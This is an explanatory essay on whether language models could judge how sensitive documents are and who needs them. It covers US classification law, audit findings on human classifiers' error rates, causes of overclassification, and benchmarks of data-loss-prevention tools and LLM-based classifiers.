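# Should language models judge how sensitive documents are and who needs to see them?

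## What is decided when a document is called sensitive or a person is said to need it?

Governments and companies that restrict access to their documents have to judge how much harm would follow if the wrong people read a document, and whether a particular person needs it for their current work. Officials, security staff and lawyers make both judgments, often with help from software that searches for set words and patterns. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could take over some of this work. A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues, and its developers then train it further to follow instructions. If someone gives it a memo and a page of rules and asks which paragraphs need protection, it will pick some out and offer reasons.

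Whether anyone should act on a language model's answer depends first on what the model was asked. The US government's rules for national security secrets are a useful example because they are public and divide the question into parts. They rest on the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). *Classified information* is information that an official has formally restricted under that order or one of its predecessors.

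The order is still in force. Michael Thomas directs the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that oversees classification across the executive branch. In ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), he named the order in August 2026 as the source of the rules. ISOO's 2 September notice (2026) uses the order's definition of classified information, and its 30 March notice (2026) applies the order to AI systems that handle such information.

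### The first decision

*Original classification* is the first decision that a piece of information needs protection. An official may make this decision only if four conditions are met. First, the official has original classification authority. Second, the government owns, produced or controls the information. Third, the information falls into one of eight categories, which include military plans and weapons, intelligence sources and methods, foreign relations, and the vulnerabilities of systems and installations. Fourth, the official concludes that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

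The level of classification depends on the damage expected from disclosure. "Damage" makes information Confidential, "serious damage" makes it Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" makes it Top Secret. The order defines damage as harm to national defence or foreign relations and tells officials to consider the information's sensitivity, value, utility and provenance, but it gives no finer scale, probabilities or worked cases. An official with significant doubt about the need to classify must leave the information unclassified, and one with significant doubt about the level must choose the lower. However, officials are to presume that disclosing information a foreign government gave in confidence would do damage. They may not classify anything to hide lawbreaking or error, to spare a person or an agency embarrassment, or to restrain competition.

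Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classification*, part of the binding rules that implement the order, an official does not have to write down the expected damage when classifying a document, but must be able to do so if somebody challenges the decision. The document itself shows who classified it, at what level and until when, with a category number as the reason. A person or program learning from past decisions would therefore see little of the reasoning behind them.

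Original classification authority belongs to the President, the Vice President, agency heads and other officials whom the President designates, and those to whom they delegate it in writing. The order limits delegation to the minimum that the work requires, and holders must take training every year. The *OCA Desktop Reference*, an archived guide for Defense Department classifiers, divides the decision into six steps, each with its own questions. This may keep an official from skipping a step, but the official still has to answer the questions. The order defines an original classification authority as "an individual authorized in writing", so as the text stands, a language model cannot hold the authority and could only advise someone who does.

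### Carrying the decision forward

Many more people may do *derivative classification*, which means quoting, summarising or rewording already classified information in a new document and marking that document to match. They don't need original classification authority, but they must take training at least every two years. They work from either an earlier marked document or a *classification guide*.

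A classification guide is close to a look-up table. The official who issues it must state precisely which elements of information need protection, the level for each, the reason, and the date or event that ends the protection. The guide also names that official and a contact for questions, and lists unclassified elements where that helps. When Obama signed the order, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) said more than two thousand guides were in use and described them as the system's "detailed operating instructions". Agencies must review their guides at least once every five years, partly to check whether disclosure is still likely to cause the expected damage.

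When a classification guide covers a fact, someone with authority has already decided whether disclosing it would cause harm. The derivative classifier only has to decide whether a sentence reveals that fact. This can still be hard, because a sentence may give away a protected fact without using any of the guide's words. Combinations are harder still, since several unclassified items may together reveal a connection that meets the test for classification. A derivative classifier can mark a combination that existing guidance covers, but must refer it to an original classification authority if it reveals something new.

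Each portion of a document gets its own marking. A portion is usually a paragraph, but titles, tables, charts and bullet points also count. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Identification and Markings*, the writer puts (TS), (S), (C) or (U) before each portion, for Top Secret, Secret, Confidential or Unclassified, and the whole document takes the highest of these markings. One Secret paragraph makes a forty-page report Secret, although the other paragraphs keep their own marks. A derivative classifier adds a name or identifier, cites the source or guide on a "Derived From" line, and carries over the longest classification period among the sources.

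The same rules cover pages that a database assembles in response to a query, which is similar to what a model does when it answers questions from a classified archive. If the agency has a way to determine the correct markings for such a page, it must use it. Otherwise the page is marked with the highest classification level of anything in the database, with a warning at the top, and nobody may use it as a source for derivative classification.

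### How protection ends

The official who first classifies information sets a date or event that will end the classification, within 10 years if possible and otherwise within 25. Longer terms, of up to 75 years, are allowed only for information that would reveal a human source or the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. Officials must also declassify information as soon as it stops meeting the standard for classification, even if the set date has not arrived.

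This follows from the 25-year rule, under which classified records of permanent historical value are automatically declassified on 31 December of the year they turn 25, even if nobody has reviewed them. An agency head can exempt specific information on nine grounds, such as that it would reveal the identity of a human source, war plans still in effect, or current vulnerabilities of installations. Further limits apply at 50 and 75 years. For an exemption, it must be clear and demonstrable that release would have the listed effect, whereas a reasonable expectation of damage was enough to classify the document in the first place. So a reviewer can release a paragraph in 2026 without implying that whoever classified it in 1996 was wrong.

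People outside government can ask an agency to review a particular document sooner, and can appeal to an interagency panel if the agency refuses or doesn't answer. According to ISOO, the panel had more than 1,200 appeals waiting in August 2026, over half of them because an agency had missed a deadline. In exceptional cases, an agency head or senior official may release information that still meets the standard for classification because the public interest outweighs the damage.

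### Need-to-know

A clearance is a finding that a person is eligible to see classified information up to some level. For access, the order also requires a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know the information. Under the U.S. Army's *Access/Control* guidance, staff must verify all three before they share anything.

The order defines *need-to-know* as a determination within the executive branch that someone "requires access to specific classified information" to perform or assist in "a lawful and authorized governmental function". It is therefore a relation between a person, an item and a task, which can be written as N(p, i, t), meaning that person p needs item i for task t. A clearance involves only a person and a level, and can be written as C(p, l), meaning that person p is eligible up to level l. If the task changes but the person and item do not, N can go from true to false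 while C stays the same. Information about clearances therefore cannot establish who needs which item.

Whether someone needs a document cannot be determined from the document either, because it depends on the task of the person asking. The order also treats wrongful refusal as a failure, since it requires agency heads to make classified information accessible "to the maximum extent possible" to people who meet the conditions. An agency may waive the need-to-know condition for historians and for some former officials. In an emergency that threatens life, an agency head may disclose information to people who are not eligible for access. An agency can also mark a document so that other agencies must ask its permission before passing it on, and then even a cleared person with an obvious need has to wait for that permission.

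### Sensitive but not classified

Much of the information the government protects falls outside these three levels. *Controlled unclassified information* (CUI) is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect, for reasons that include privacy and security. Obama's order *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2010) created a single programme for it to replace each agency's own markings and procedures. Deciding whether something is CUI means looking for a law, regulation or policy that covers it, and there is no general test of damage to national security.

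Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone may request a federal record, and the agency must release it unless an *exemption*, a legal ground for withholding, applies. There are exemptions for properly classified information, trade secrets, personal privacy, law-enforcement records and the internal advice that officials exchange before a decision. A declassified paragraph can therefore still be withheld, because an agency that declassifies information on review must release it only if no other law justifies withholding it.

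### One memo, two readers

Suppose an engineer at a coastal test range writes a three-paragraph memo about a new radar. The first paragraph is about the crew losing track of a small drone as it passed the lighthouse on Gull Rock. The second is about the car park closing on Friday for resurfacing. The third is about the display freezing twice while a passenger ferry was going by and recovering once the ferry had gone. The programme's classification guide lists the radar's maximum range against small aircraft as Secret until 2041, but has no entry on interference.

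The first paragraph contains no figure for the range, but anyone with a chart can measure the distance from the radar to the lighthouse, so the engineer marks the paragraph (S) and cites the guide. The engineer marks the paragraph about the car park (U).

The paragraph about the ferry is the difficult one. It plausibly belongs to the category of vulnerabilities, but that alone does not make it classified. If an ordinary ship's radar can blank the display, an enemy could do the same on purpose, and the damage would be easy to describe. If a loose cable on the test rig caused the fault, there is nothing to protect. The engineer, who has no original classification authority, must protect the paragraph for now and promptly send it to the agency with authority over the subject, which then has thirty days to decide. Whoever decides will want information that is not in the memo: whether the fault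 affects every set, whether a repair is on the way and whether foreign navies have already noticed.

Now two people ask to read the memo. Ruiz and Baker both have Secret clearances and have signed the agreement. Ruiz is choosing sites for the next six radars and needs the range. Baker has to repair the display and needs the paragraph about the ferry, but can probably do the job without knowing how far the radar sees. Because need-to-know applies to specific information, each might properly receive a different part of the memo. But if one of Ruiz's sites overlooks a shipping lane, Ruiz also has a good claim to the ferry paragraph, and someone who had not seen the list of sites could not tell. If Ruiz moves to the payroll office next month, Ruiz may well keep the clearance but will no longer need the memo.

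### Four jobs for a model

An agency could ask a model to *mark new documents*. The model could mark the lighthouse paragraph by applying a written rule, with some understanding of charts and distances, but the ferry paragraph would require a new judgment about harm, which the order reserves for an original classifier. Much of the model's usefulness would depend on recognizing this difference and passing the ferry paragraph to a person instead of forcing it under the nearest entry in the guide.

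It could *review old documents for release*, reading records to find what the agency must withhold or redact. Archivists often call this sensitivity review. Declassification guides, the nine exemptions and the grounds in FOIA provide written rules for much of this work, but several of the rules require a judgment about present conditions. Whether the ferry paragraph could be released in thirty years' time would depend on whether it revealed a *current* vulnerability, so the reviewer would need to know whether anyone still used the radar and whether the fault had been fixed. The reviewer must also spot information that belongs to other agencies and refer it to them.

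*Stopping outgoing messages* is the job of data-loss prevention (DLP) software, which inspects files and emails and blocks or flags those that seem to carry sensitive data out of an organisation. If the memo still has its markings, a simple rule that blocks anything marked (S) from leaving by ordinary email is enough. But if the engineer retypes the sentence about the lighthouse in a note to a supplier, without the marking, the software has to decide again whether the sentence is sensitive, with less context and while the sender waits. A company may have no guide for the software to apply, only a page of general policy.

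The last job is *answering a request for access*. A program can check clearances and signed agreements, because these are on record. It can also follow the standing distribution lists that agencies keep for some classified information and must update at least once a year. When no list covers a request, somebody has to make a new judgment, because no guide could have an entry for every combination of person, item and task. The classification level already reflects the expected damage, so the main question left is whether Baker's task calls for this paragraph.

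ISOO forbids agency staff to enter classified information or CUI into an AI system that is connected to the internet or to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or into any environment that lacks the required accreditation or protection. Staff therefore could not use a public chatbot for any of the four jobs, and the model would have to run inside a system that the agency has approved for the material.

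### Two ways to be wrong

A *miss* is a sensitive item that the judge, human or machine, treats as harmless. A *false alarm* is a harmless item that the judge treats as sensitive. *Recall* is the share of sensitive items that the judge catches, and *precision* is the share of flagged items that really are sensitive:

recall = caught ÷ (caught + missed)

precision = caught ÷ (caught + false alarms)

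A precision figure means little unless one also knows how common sensitive items were in the test. Among a thousand paragraphs, fifty of them sensitive, a model might flag eighty and be right about forty. It has then missed ten sensitive paragraphs and raised forty false alarms, so its recall is 80% and its precision 50%. If only five of the thousand were sensitive and the model erred at the same rates, it would catch four and raise about forty-two false alarms. Its recall would still be 80%, but its precision would drop to about 9%, and a person checking the flags would find more than ten harmless paragraphs for every sensitive one. With requests for access, the corresponding errors are letting in someone who has no need and turning away someone who does.

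A model that flags more paragraphs will usually miss fewer sensitive ones but raise more false alarms, so how much it should flag depends on which error does more harm. The Obama administration partly settled this for classification with the rule that significant doubt counts against classifying. An agency that set its model to flag every doubtful paragraph and treated each flag as the decision would reverse that rule. Flags do less harm if they only send a paragraph to a person for review, provided that person has time to read it.

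Both measures also depend on somebody knowing the right answers. The guide supplies one for the lighthouse paragraph, but the only answer for the ferry paragraph is whatever an original classifier decides. A second classifier with the same training and facts might decide differently.

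## How often do trained people get it right?

People trained to classify documents can disagree, so someone else has to judge how accurate any one of them is. In the United States, the judge has usually been an auditor from ISOO, from an agency's inspector general (its internal watchdog) or from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. Together, these auditors have published results on a few thousand documents out of many millions, and they haven't all counted the same things as errors.

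### The records pulled back from the shelves

The most detailed check is ISOO's *Withdrawal of Records from Public Access at the National Archives* (2006). From 1999 on, agencies rechecked records on the Archives' open shelves for secrets that earlier reviewers had released by mistake, and the Archives withdrew at least 25,315 records. After the historian Matthew Aid complained, ISOO's auditors examined 1,353 of them and sorted them into three groups.

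The auditors called a withdrawal *appropriate* if at least some of the information in the record clearly met the standard for continued classification. They called it *inappropriate* if clearly none of the information did, or if an agency had reclassified the record without following the proper procedure. They called it *questionable* if the guide was too vague, if reviewers had treated similar information differently elsewhere, or if the auditors wanted more research. They judged 64% of the withdrawals appropriate, 24% inappropriate and 12% questionable.

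J. William Leonard, who directed ISOO at the time, wrote in the accompanying *ISOO Director's Message* that trained classifiers with the latest guides "got it clearly right only 64% of the time". This figure is closer to precision than to overall accuracy, because the auditors looked only at records that had been withdrawn. They could estimate how many of the withdrawals were right, but not how many secrets the agencies had missed.

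The 64% also pools five separate efforts with very different results:

| Effort | Records withdrawn | Sampled | Appropriate | Questionable | Inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA, State Department intelligence files | 3,147 | 427 | 50% | 18% | 32% |
| CIA, files a researcher had copied to the internet | 254 | 138 | 78% | 9% | 13% |
| Air Force | 17,702 | 403 | 74% | 18% | 8% |
| Kennedy Library | 816 | 251 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
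| Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) | 134 | 134 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

FEMA's records account for about ten of the 24 percentage points. The agency had properly declassified all 134 itself and, under the rules at the time, could not reverse that decision, so the auditors counted every one as inappropriate even if the contents might have met the standard. Leaving FEMA out lowers the inappropriate share to about 15%. The Air Force accounted for 70% of all withdrawals but only 30% of the sample. Weighting the five efforts by the number of records each one withdrew gives roughly 71% appropriate, 17% questionable and 12% inappropriate.

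The sampling was also rough. For the State Department files, the auditors planned to draw ten records at random from each of 42 boxes, but other staff were scanning or reviewing many of the boxes, so the auditors took larger samples from 27. For the Air Force files, they went through every third project on a list, and when a box was missing, they took the next relevant one on the shelf. They also judged some Air Force records by a newer, more permissive guide than the one the reviewers had used.

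Some of the inappropriate withdrawals were deliberate. The CIA admitted that it had pulled wholly unclassified records from the State Department files so that nobody could tell which of the missing records were sensitive. On the other hand, the auditors were lenient about what counted as appropriate. In the internet collection, about 45% of the records whose withdrawal they judged appropriate were classified only because a CIA official's name appeared on the list of recipients.

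The Kennedy Library's 98% is odd too. In one group of 612 Kennedy records, the agencies that owned the information had ruled on 269 by the time of the audit and found 156 of those unclassified or fit for release in full. The auditors may have sampled different records, or they may have thought a record could meet the standard even if the agency saw no reason to keep it secret. Either way, the 98% measures agreement with ISOO's auditors, who aren't the only people qualified to judge.

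The audit is also the best public evidence of misses. Every appropriate withdrawal was a record that the public had been able to read although it still contained classified information. ISOO blamed reviewers who misread their guidance or failed to recognise another agency's secrets. Inconsistent labels also caused some misses. On the State Department files, reviewers wrote "R" on the paper tabs for both "release" and "refer", and "D" for both "deny" and "declassified". It is unclear how often such misses happened. The CIA went through about 50,000 pages of the series behind the internet collection and withdrew 1,243 of them, or 2.5%, but it had chosen that series because it already suspected a problem.

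### Wrong marks and wrong decisions

For *DoD Evaluation of Over-Classification of National Security Information* (2013), the Defense Department's inspector general reviewed 220 classified documents and judged 23 of them, about 10%, to be misclassified or over-classified. In all, 70% of the documents had discrepancies, and every email contained an error in marking or classification. Most of the other faults were in the paperwork. Just over half the documents had something wrong in the block that names the classifier and the source, and some still cited an order that Obama's had replaced.

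In the radar memo, if the engineer marks the lighthouse paragraph (S) but forgets to cite the guide, the decision is right despite the faulty marking. Marking the car park paragraph (S) would be the wrong decision even if the engineer filled in every line of the block correctly. A missing line doesn't expose a secret or hide anything harmless, but it still matters because a reader who thinks the classification is mistaken won't know whom to ask.

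For GAO's *Managing Sensitive Information* (2006), auditors read 111 recently classified documents from five offices under the Secretary of Defense. They found at least one marking error in 84% and questioned the classification itself in 26%, usually because the document treated similar information inconsistently or because some of the information did not seem to meet the criteria. According to FAS's *Basic Failures Abound in Classification Program*, ISOO questioned the classification of over 25% of the more than a thousand documents it examined in 2008. In ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), inspectors found errors or discrepancies in 34% of 161 documents, most often a missing list of sources, but the office gave no separate figure for wrong classification decisions.

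| Review | Documents | Any fault, or any marking fault | Decision wrong or in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISOO, 2006 | 1,353 withdrawn records | no figure | 36% |
| GAO, 2006 | 111 | 84% | 26% |
| ISOO, fiscal 2008, via FAS | over 1,000 | no figure | over 25% |
| DoD Inspector General, 2013 | 220 | 70% | about 10% |
| ISOO, fiscal 2024 | 161 | 34% | no figure |

Only the right-hand column bears on judgment, and its figures range from about a tenth to over a third. The reviewers' methods probably explain as much of that range as the classifiers do. "In doubt" is a looser standard than "wrong", and the 2006 audit covered old records that agencies were already disputing.

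Appeals produce higher figures than audits. The interagency panel ruled on 33 documents in fiscal 2024 and released 26 of them in whole or in part. But people appeal when they expect to win, and information can stop being sensitive while they wait, so a release doesn't prove that the original decision to classify was wrong. Officials' guesses have also been higher than the auditors' error rates. A deputy under secretary of defense told Congress in 2004 that perhaps 50% of information was overclassified, including information classified at too high a level. That estimate deserves some weight because the official was experienced, but it was an impression and did not come from a sample.

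### Out-of-date guides

A derivative classifier can follow a guide faithfully and still protect information that no longer needs protection. In 2008, ISOO found that 67% of the guides in use had not been updated in five years, although the rules called for a review at least every five years. In 2022, the Defense Department's inspector general warned that inaccurate or incomplete guides "increase the risk" of both overclassification and underclassification, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon's classification system lacks consistency, IG finds* (2022).

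More recent checks are limited. In fiscal 2024, ISOO's inspectors reviewed, line by line, nine guides from the Commerce and State Departments and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, and eight fell short in some way. Two did not give a classification level for each item. Three gave no specific reasons or left too much of the decision to the reader. One agency had a good guide, but none of the employees the inspectors interviewed used it or knew it existed. Nine guides are too few to represent thousands, and the Pentagon's inspector general was much more satisfied with the contents of 254 guides in 2013. Still, the people who wrote the guides must have caused some of the errors that auditors attributed to classifiers.

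### Why nobody knows how many decisions there are

ISOO's last government-wide count, for 2017, was 58,501 original classification decisions and 49 million derivative ones. There were more than 800 derivative decisions for each original one, so a bad original decision can be repeated many times. Lauren Harper, who cites these figures in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (September 2026), explains that ISOO stopped publishing totals because the agencies' data were too poor and inconsistent to use. In its fiscal 2024 report, ISOO gave no count of decisions, but it counted 1,661 officials with original classification authority and said many don't need it. At one agency, none of the four officials with this authority had used it in nearly 15 years.

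The old totals were estimates. William Cira, then ISOO's acting director, told FAS that "an actual count is not feasible" and that agencies took samples and extrapolated, almost always without a statistician. In 2016 the State Department's inspector general found that the department had left classified documents from the Secretary of State's office out of its count. GAO had found that different parts of the Pentagon disagreed about what to include. It isn't obvious, for example, whether forwarding a Secret email is a new decision. One agency told ISOO in 2024 that it had created hundreds of classified documents, and the inspectors found that most were email replies and forwards.

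Nobody can draw a proper random sample of documents without a list of them. GAO gave this as the reason its 111 documents could not represent the Pentagon as a whole. The missing totals therefore make the error rates less reliable too.

### Why people classify too much

Official inquiries have complained of excessive secrecy since the 1950s. The best known, a bipartisan commission led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, concluded in 1997 that agencies too often used classification to keep the public from understanding how they made policy. It blamed a deep-rooted "culture of secrecy" and asked Congress for a law allowing classification only where there was a demonstrable need, but Congress largely ignored the advice.

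*Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability* (Goitein and Shapiro, 2011), a report from the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, explains overclassification in terms of officials' incentives. Officials may face punishment or public blame if they classify too little, whereas classifying too much saves them time and helps them avoid scrutiny, and they almost never hear about it again.

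The lack of penalties in practice is the best documented part of this account. In 2013 the Pentagon's inspector general interviewed 150 classifiers, who knew that sanctions for wrongful classification existed but could not point to a case where they had been applied. The office found no rewards for accuracy either. In 2006 Leonard had said of challenges, sanctions and audits, "They just haven't been used", as quoted in FAS's *Archive Audit Suggests Overclassification is Rampant*. Nobody has shown that penalties would help. That would take a trial like the one Goitein and Shapiro proposed, with spot audits of individual classifiers and consequences for repeated failure.

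It is harder to show that officials act out of fear. Over 60% of the derivative classifiers in the 2013 evaluation had seen similar information marked at different levels, and most of those had used the higher level in their own documents. The inspector general called this a "better-safe-than-sorry approach". A frightened official would do this, but so would a conscientious one, or one who wanted to avoid an argument with the security office. It also goes against the rule that officials should choose the lower level when they have significant doubt.

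There is plenty of evidence that people overclassify because it is easy. The inspector general found email programs that offered a default marking, which users accepted without thinking, and a template that stamped SECRET on a report with "nothing significant to report". A 1976 CIA history of classification, which Unredacted's *CIA's Overclassification Practices Declassified* describes, mentions offices that had no Confidential stamp, where the secretary stamped a paper Secret if the officer forgot to mark it. One office routinely added more closely guarded material to its reports to get them onto a faster printing press. The history also found that the government cut the number of authorised classifiers from 1.5 million to 55,000 between 1957 and 1971, with little sign of a matching drop in classified paper. Better software might help or hurt. ISOO now recommends tools that fill in standard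 markings on emails, whereas in 2013 the inspector general complained about tools that filled in too much.

Concealment certainly happens. In 1947 an official of the Atomic Energy Commission ordered staff to classify documents about radiation experiments on people if the documents might turn public opinion or lead to lawsuits. The CIA's decoy withdrawals were a different kind of concealment, meant to protect real secrets. No one knows how common either kind is. The Pentagon's inspector general did not believe that any of the overclassification found in 2013 was hiding lawbreaking or embarrassment, but a reader can seldom tell from a finished document why the writer marked it.

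Harper attributes inconsistency mainly to vague standards. The State Department may agree to release a document that the CIA then insists on keeping secret, and the two have no shared definition of damage to settle the dispute. The 2006 audit supports this explanation. Air Force reviewers were looking for intelligence methods, which a detailed guide covered, and they were right about those more often than about information belonging to twenty or more other agencies. The auditors often classed a record as questionable because the guide was not specific enough. But vagueness alone should produce errors in both directions, so something else must make reviewers err towards secrecy, probably the uneven penalties.

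Harper's proposed reforms follow from these explanations. Congress would set the classification rules by statute and have a task force under ISOO define "damage to the national security". Leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify would pay financial penalties, and staff who successfully challenged a classification would receive awards. Agencies would count their decisions by a common method, which is the reform that would most help anyone trying to measure accuracy. They would also publish annual audits and spend a sum equal to 10% of their classification costs on declassification. The National Archives would gain the power to declassify other agencies' older records, and its budget would double.

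### What counts as too much

The Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010 did not define over-classification, so ISOO told inspectors general that information is over-classified if it fails one or more of the order's basic standards for classification. A diplomat's paragraph on wedding customs in Dagestan, which Goitein and Shapiro found marked Confidential, would presumably count as over-classified. Information marked Top Secret that should have been Secret would not, at least as the definition is worded, because a separate section of the order covers classification levels. The deputy under secretary's 50% can't be compared directly with the inspectors' figures because it included such cases and their definition did not.

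Steven Aftergood of FAS thought ISOO's definition missed the real problem. The order allows officials to classify an almost unlimited amount of information but never requires them to. Aftergood would call information overclassified, even if it met every standard, when secrecy got in the way of something more important, such as sharing information with those who could use it or letting the public consent to a major policy. The Justice Department's inspector general applied ISOO's definition and found no widespread misclassification. Under Aftergood's definition, the department's secret legal opinions on the bulk collection of Americans' phone records would have been overclassified. In FAS's *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark*, Aftergood objected that the Pentagon inspector general's office had studied how officials classified information but ignored what they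 classified, and he asked it to withdraw the report.

Aftergood is right that a system can look healthy under the narrow definition while hiding things the public ought to know. But an auditor can apply that definition by checking a document against a guide. The broad definition requires a judgment about what citizens are entitled to decide, and two honest auditors could easily disagree about that. Any error rate for human classifiers depends on which definition the auditor picked.

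### The case for caution

Defenders of cautious classification can reply that the two errors are not equally bad. An agency can release a document next year, but it can't take one back once a foreign government has read it, and in extreme cases people may die. Suppose *p* is the probability that disclosure would do harm, *L* is the loss if it does, and *C* is the cost of keeping a harmless item secret. Secrecy then has the lower expected cost when

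*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*).

If releasing a harmful document does 99 times as much damage as classifying a harmless one, an official should classify any document with more than a 1% chance of doing harm. Many of the documents classified this way may turn out to be harmless, and an auditor will count them as errors even though the official weighed the odds correctly. A high rate of overclassification therefore does not prove bad judgment.

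The argument assumes that *C* is small, which there are good reasons to doubt. The 9/11 Commission found that agencies had failed to share what they knew, including the CIA's knowledge that a future hijacker had entered the country. It blamed a system that required people to show a need to know before others would share information with them. That failure couldn't be undone either. Needless secrecy also weakens the protection of real secrets, because more people need clearances for ordinary work and they lose respect for the markings. A Pentagon committee compared this effect to Prohibition as early as 1956.

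Releasing a document later isn't easy in practice either. The appeals panel has a long backlog, and in fiscal 2024 it decided only 14 appeals and closed 44 others without a ruling. Someone who classifies a document over a 1% risk may be reasoning well, but they aren't following the order's rule on significant doubt.

### What a model would be up against

A language model that marked documents should be compared with people on the decisions themselves, which auditors have found wrong or doubtful 10% to 36% of the time. The 70% and 84% figures would be the wrong comparison, because software that always filled in the "Derived From" line could beat people on those without judging anything.

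Even the better figures cover only part of the job. Apart from the 2006 audit, whose records had once been released, these reviews drew on documents that somebody had already classified. They can show that a person marked too much, but they provide very little evidence about sensitive paragraphs left unmarked, the error a security officer fears most. None of them had several classifiers independently mark the same new document, so there is no good figure for how often competent people disagree. A model that departs from the human marking on one paragraph in five could therefore be worse or better than the people, and unreliable human labels will distort its score. There is no baseline for need-to-know, because none of these reviews measured how often recipients had needed the documents they received, or how often someone who needed a document was turned away.

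## What is the track record of automated data-loss-prevention tools?

Software already does one of the four jobs, stopping outgoing messages, and some organisations have used it for more than a decade. Besides outgoing emails and uploads, many data-loss-prevention (DLP) tools check stored files and files being copied to a USB stick. When a tool finds something that looks sensitive, it can log the event, warn the user or block the transfer.

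### How the tools decide

The simplest tools search for *keywords and patterns*. A keyword list might include the names of secret projects. A pattern describes the shape of a string, such as three digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen and four digits for a US Social Security number. Some tools also check 16-digit card numbers with a formula that combines the digits into a sum. The sum is a multiple of 10 for every genuine card number, but also for one random number in ten, so a company with 16-digit order numbers can expect many false alarms.

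Patterns should work best on the passwords and access keys that programmers leave in their code by mistake, because many of these have a fixed format. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) tested nine tools on code from 818 public projects, in which 15,084 of 97,479 candidate strings were real secrets. Depending on the tool, 25% to 99% of the alarms were false, and 14% to 99% of the secrets went undetected. Many false alarms came from patterns that were too general, and many misses came from faulty patterns or skipped file types. Ordinary prose is even harder to check with patterns, since a sentence like the radar memo's about the lighthouse can give away a Secret range without containing a digit.

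*Exact matching* looks for data that the organisation already knows to be sensitive. The software converts each customer's account number, or each secret file, into a hash, a short code that is always the same for the same input. It then hashes outgoing material and looks for the same codes. False alarms are rare, but the method misses sensitive data that the organisation hasn't listed, and a file with even one character changed no longer matches.

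*Fingerprinting* can still match text after small changes because it hashes short overlapping runs of words. "The crew lost the drone as it passed the lighthouse" contains eight runs of three words. If someone changes "lost" to "missed", five of the eight remain, which may be enough for a match. But "off Gull Rock the set stopped seeing its target" shares no runs with the original, although a reader with a chart could work out the same range from it. *A Holistic View on Data Protection for Sharing, Communicating, and Computing Environments* (2022), a survey of these methods, lists failing to detect modified data as a weakness. It also notes that one fingerprinting system needed an extensive index of normal documents as well as sensitive ones. Without the normal documents, a standard legal footer could make a public brochure match a secret contract.

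*User-applied labels* leave the judgment to the author. Someone writing an email picks "Confidential" from a menu, and the DLP tool only has to read it. This works for any content, including the paragraph about the ferry, which no pattern would catch. It fails if the author forgets the label, picks the wrong one or accepts a default without thinking, as the Pentagon's inspector general found email users doing. The label can also be lost when somebody copies a sentence into a new message.

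A correct label protects a document only if other software enforces it. Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an assistant that answers questions using a user's emails and files, is meant to exclude anything with a label that the organisation has blocked. In January 2026 customers began reporting that it was summarising such emails anyway. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Office 365 IT Pros, 2026) quotes Microsoft's advisory, which attributed the problem to a "code issue" affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February, about three weeks after the first report.

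Microsoft confirmed the fault to the BBC and said the user had written the emails involved. That limits the harm, although TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) pointed out that a sent reply may include the message it answers. Users had labelled their emails correctly, and their organisations had written the right rule. Office 365 IT Pros remarked that Sent Items is an obvious folder to test.

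*Trained text classifiers* are given examples of documents that an organisation considers sensitive and documents that it doesn't, and learn which words and phrases distinguish them. They can then score documents that nobody has listed or labelled. But a classifier trained only on one company's documents may misclassify a newspaper article or a recipe, because it resembles neither the sensitive nor the non-sensitive examples.

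Researchers argued in 2011 that keyword lists and hashing were too coarse to capture what makes a document secret. Their training method, "supplement and adjust", added outside documents to the company's own and then adjusted the classifier's cut-off. They reported a low *false discovery rate*, which is the share of flagged documents that are harmless. This rate is 100% minus precision, so it also depends on how many sensitive documents the testers included.

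*Language models* are the newest method. Someone can give a model the policy in ordinary words and ask whether a message breaks it, without first collecting thousands of examples. A model can also check another tool's results. According to GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy*, the code-hosting company has added a step that checks the context of a suspected password, because a string can have the right format without being a secret.

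### A language model against the patterns

*Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026) compared TorchSight, a system built on a language model, with older and newer alternatives. TorchSight runs on the organisation's own computers, so documents do not have to be sent to an outside company to check whether they are secret. It uses Qwen 3.5 27B, a model that anyone can download, which Dobrovolskyi trained further on 78,358 examples, more than half of them written by GPT-4. The model sorts each document into one of seven categories: personal, financial, medical, confidential, credentials (such as passwords), malicious (such as phishing emails) or safe.

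One test set contained 1,000 synthetic documents covering all seven categories, 250 of them safe. The other contained 500 documents from public collections, including emails from the energy company Enron, medical transcriptions and phishing emails.

| System | Right category, synthetic set | Right category, public set | False alarms on the 250 safe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TorchSight | 95.0% | 93.8% | 2.0% |
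| Qwen 3.5 27B without the extra training | 86.3% | 86.6% | no figure |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79.9% | no figure | 22.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.9% | 86.4% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 76.9% | 65.8% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.4% | 82.0% | 63.2% |
| 48 patterns | 52.7% | no figure | 12.8% |

The last column matters most for DLP. The patterns raised fewer false alarms than any of the four commercial models, which tended to flag harmless technical text as dangerous. This doesn't show that commercial models are generally bad at the job, because all four date from 2025 and have successors. Dobrovolskyi also gave them the instructions TorchSight was trained on, without adapting the wording to any of them.

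The first two columns slightly understate TorchSight's performance, because they count a medical record filed under "personal" or "confidential" as an error, although a DLP tool would still have stopped it. TorchSight filed 22 of the 100 synthetic medical documents under "personal" and 10 under "confidential". The paper's precision and recall figures imply that TorchSight labeled only seven of the 750 unsafe documents as safe.

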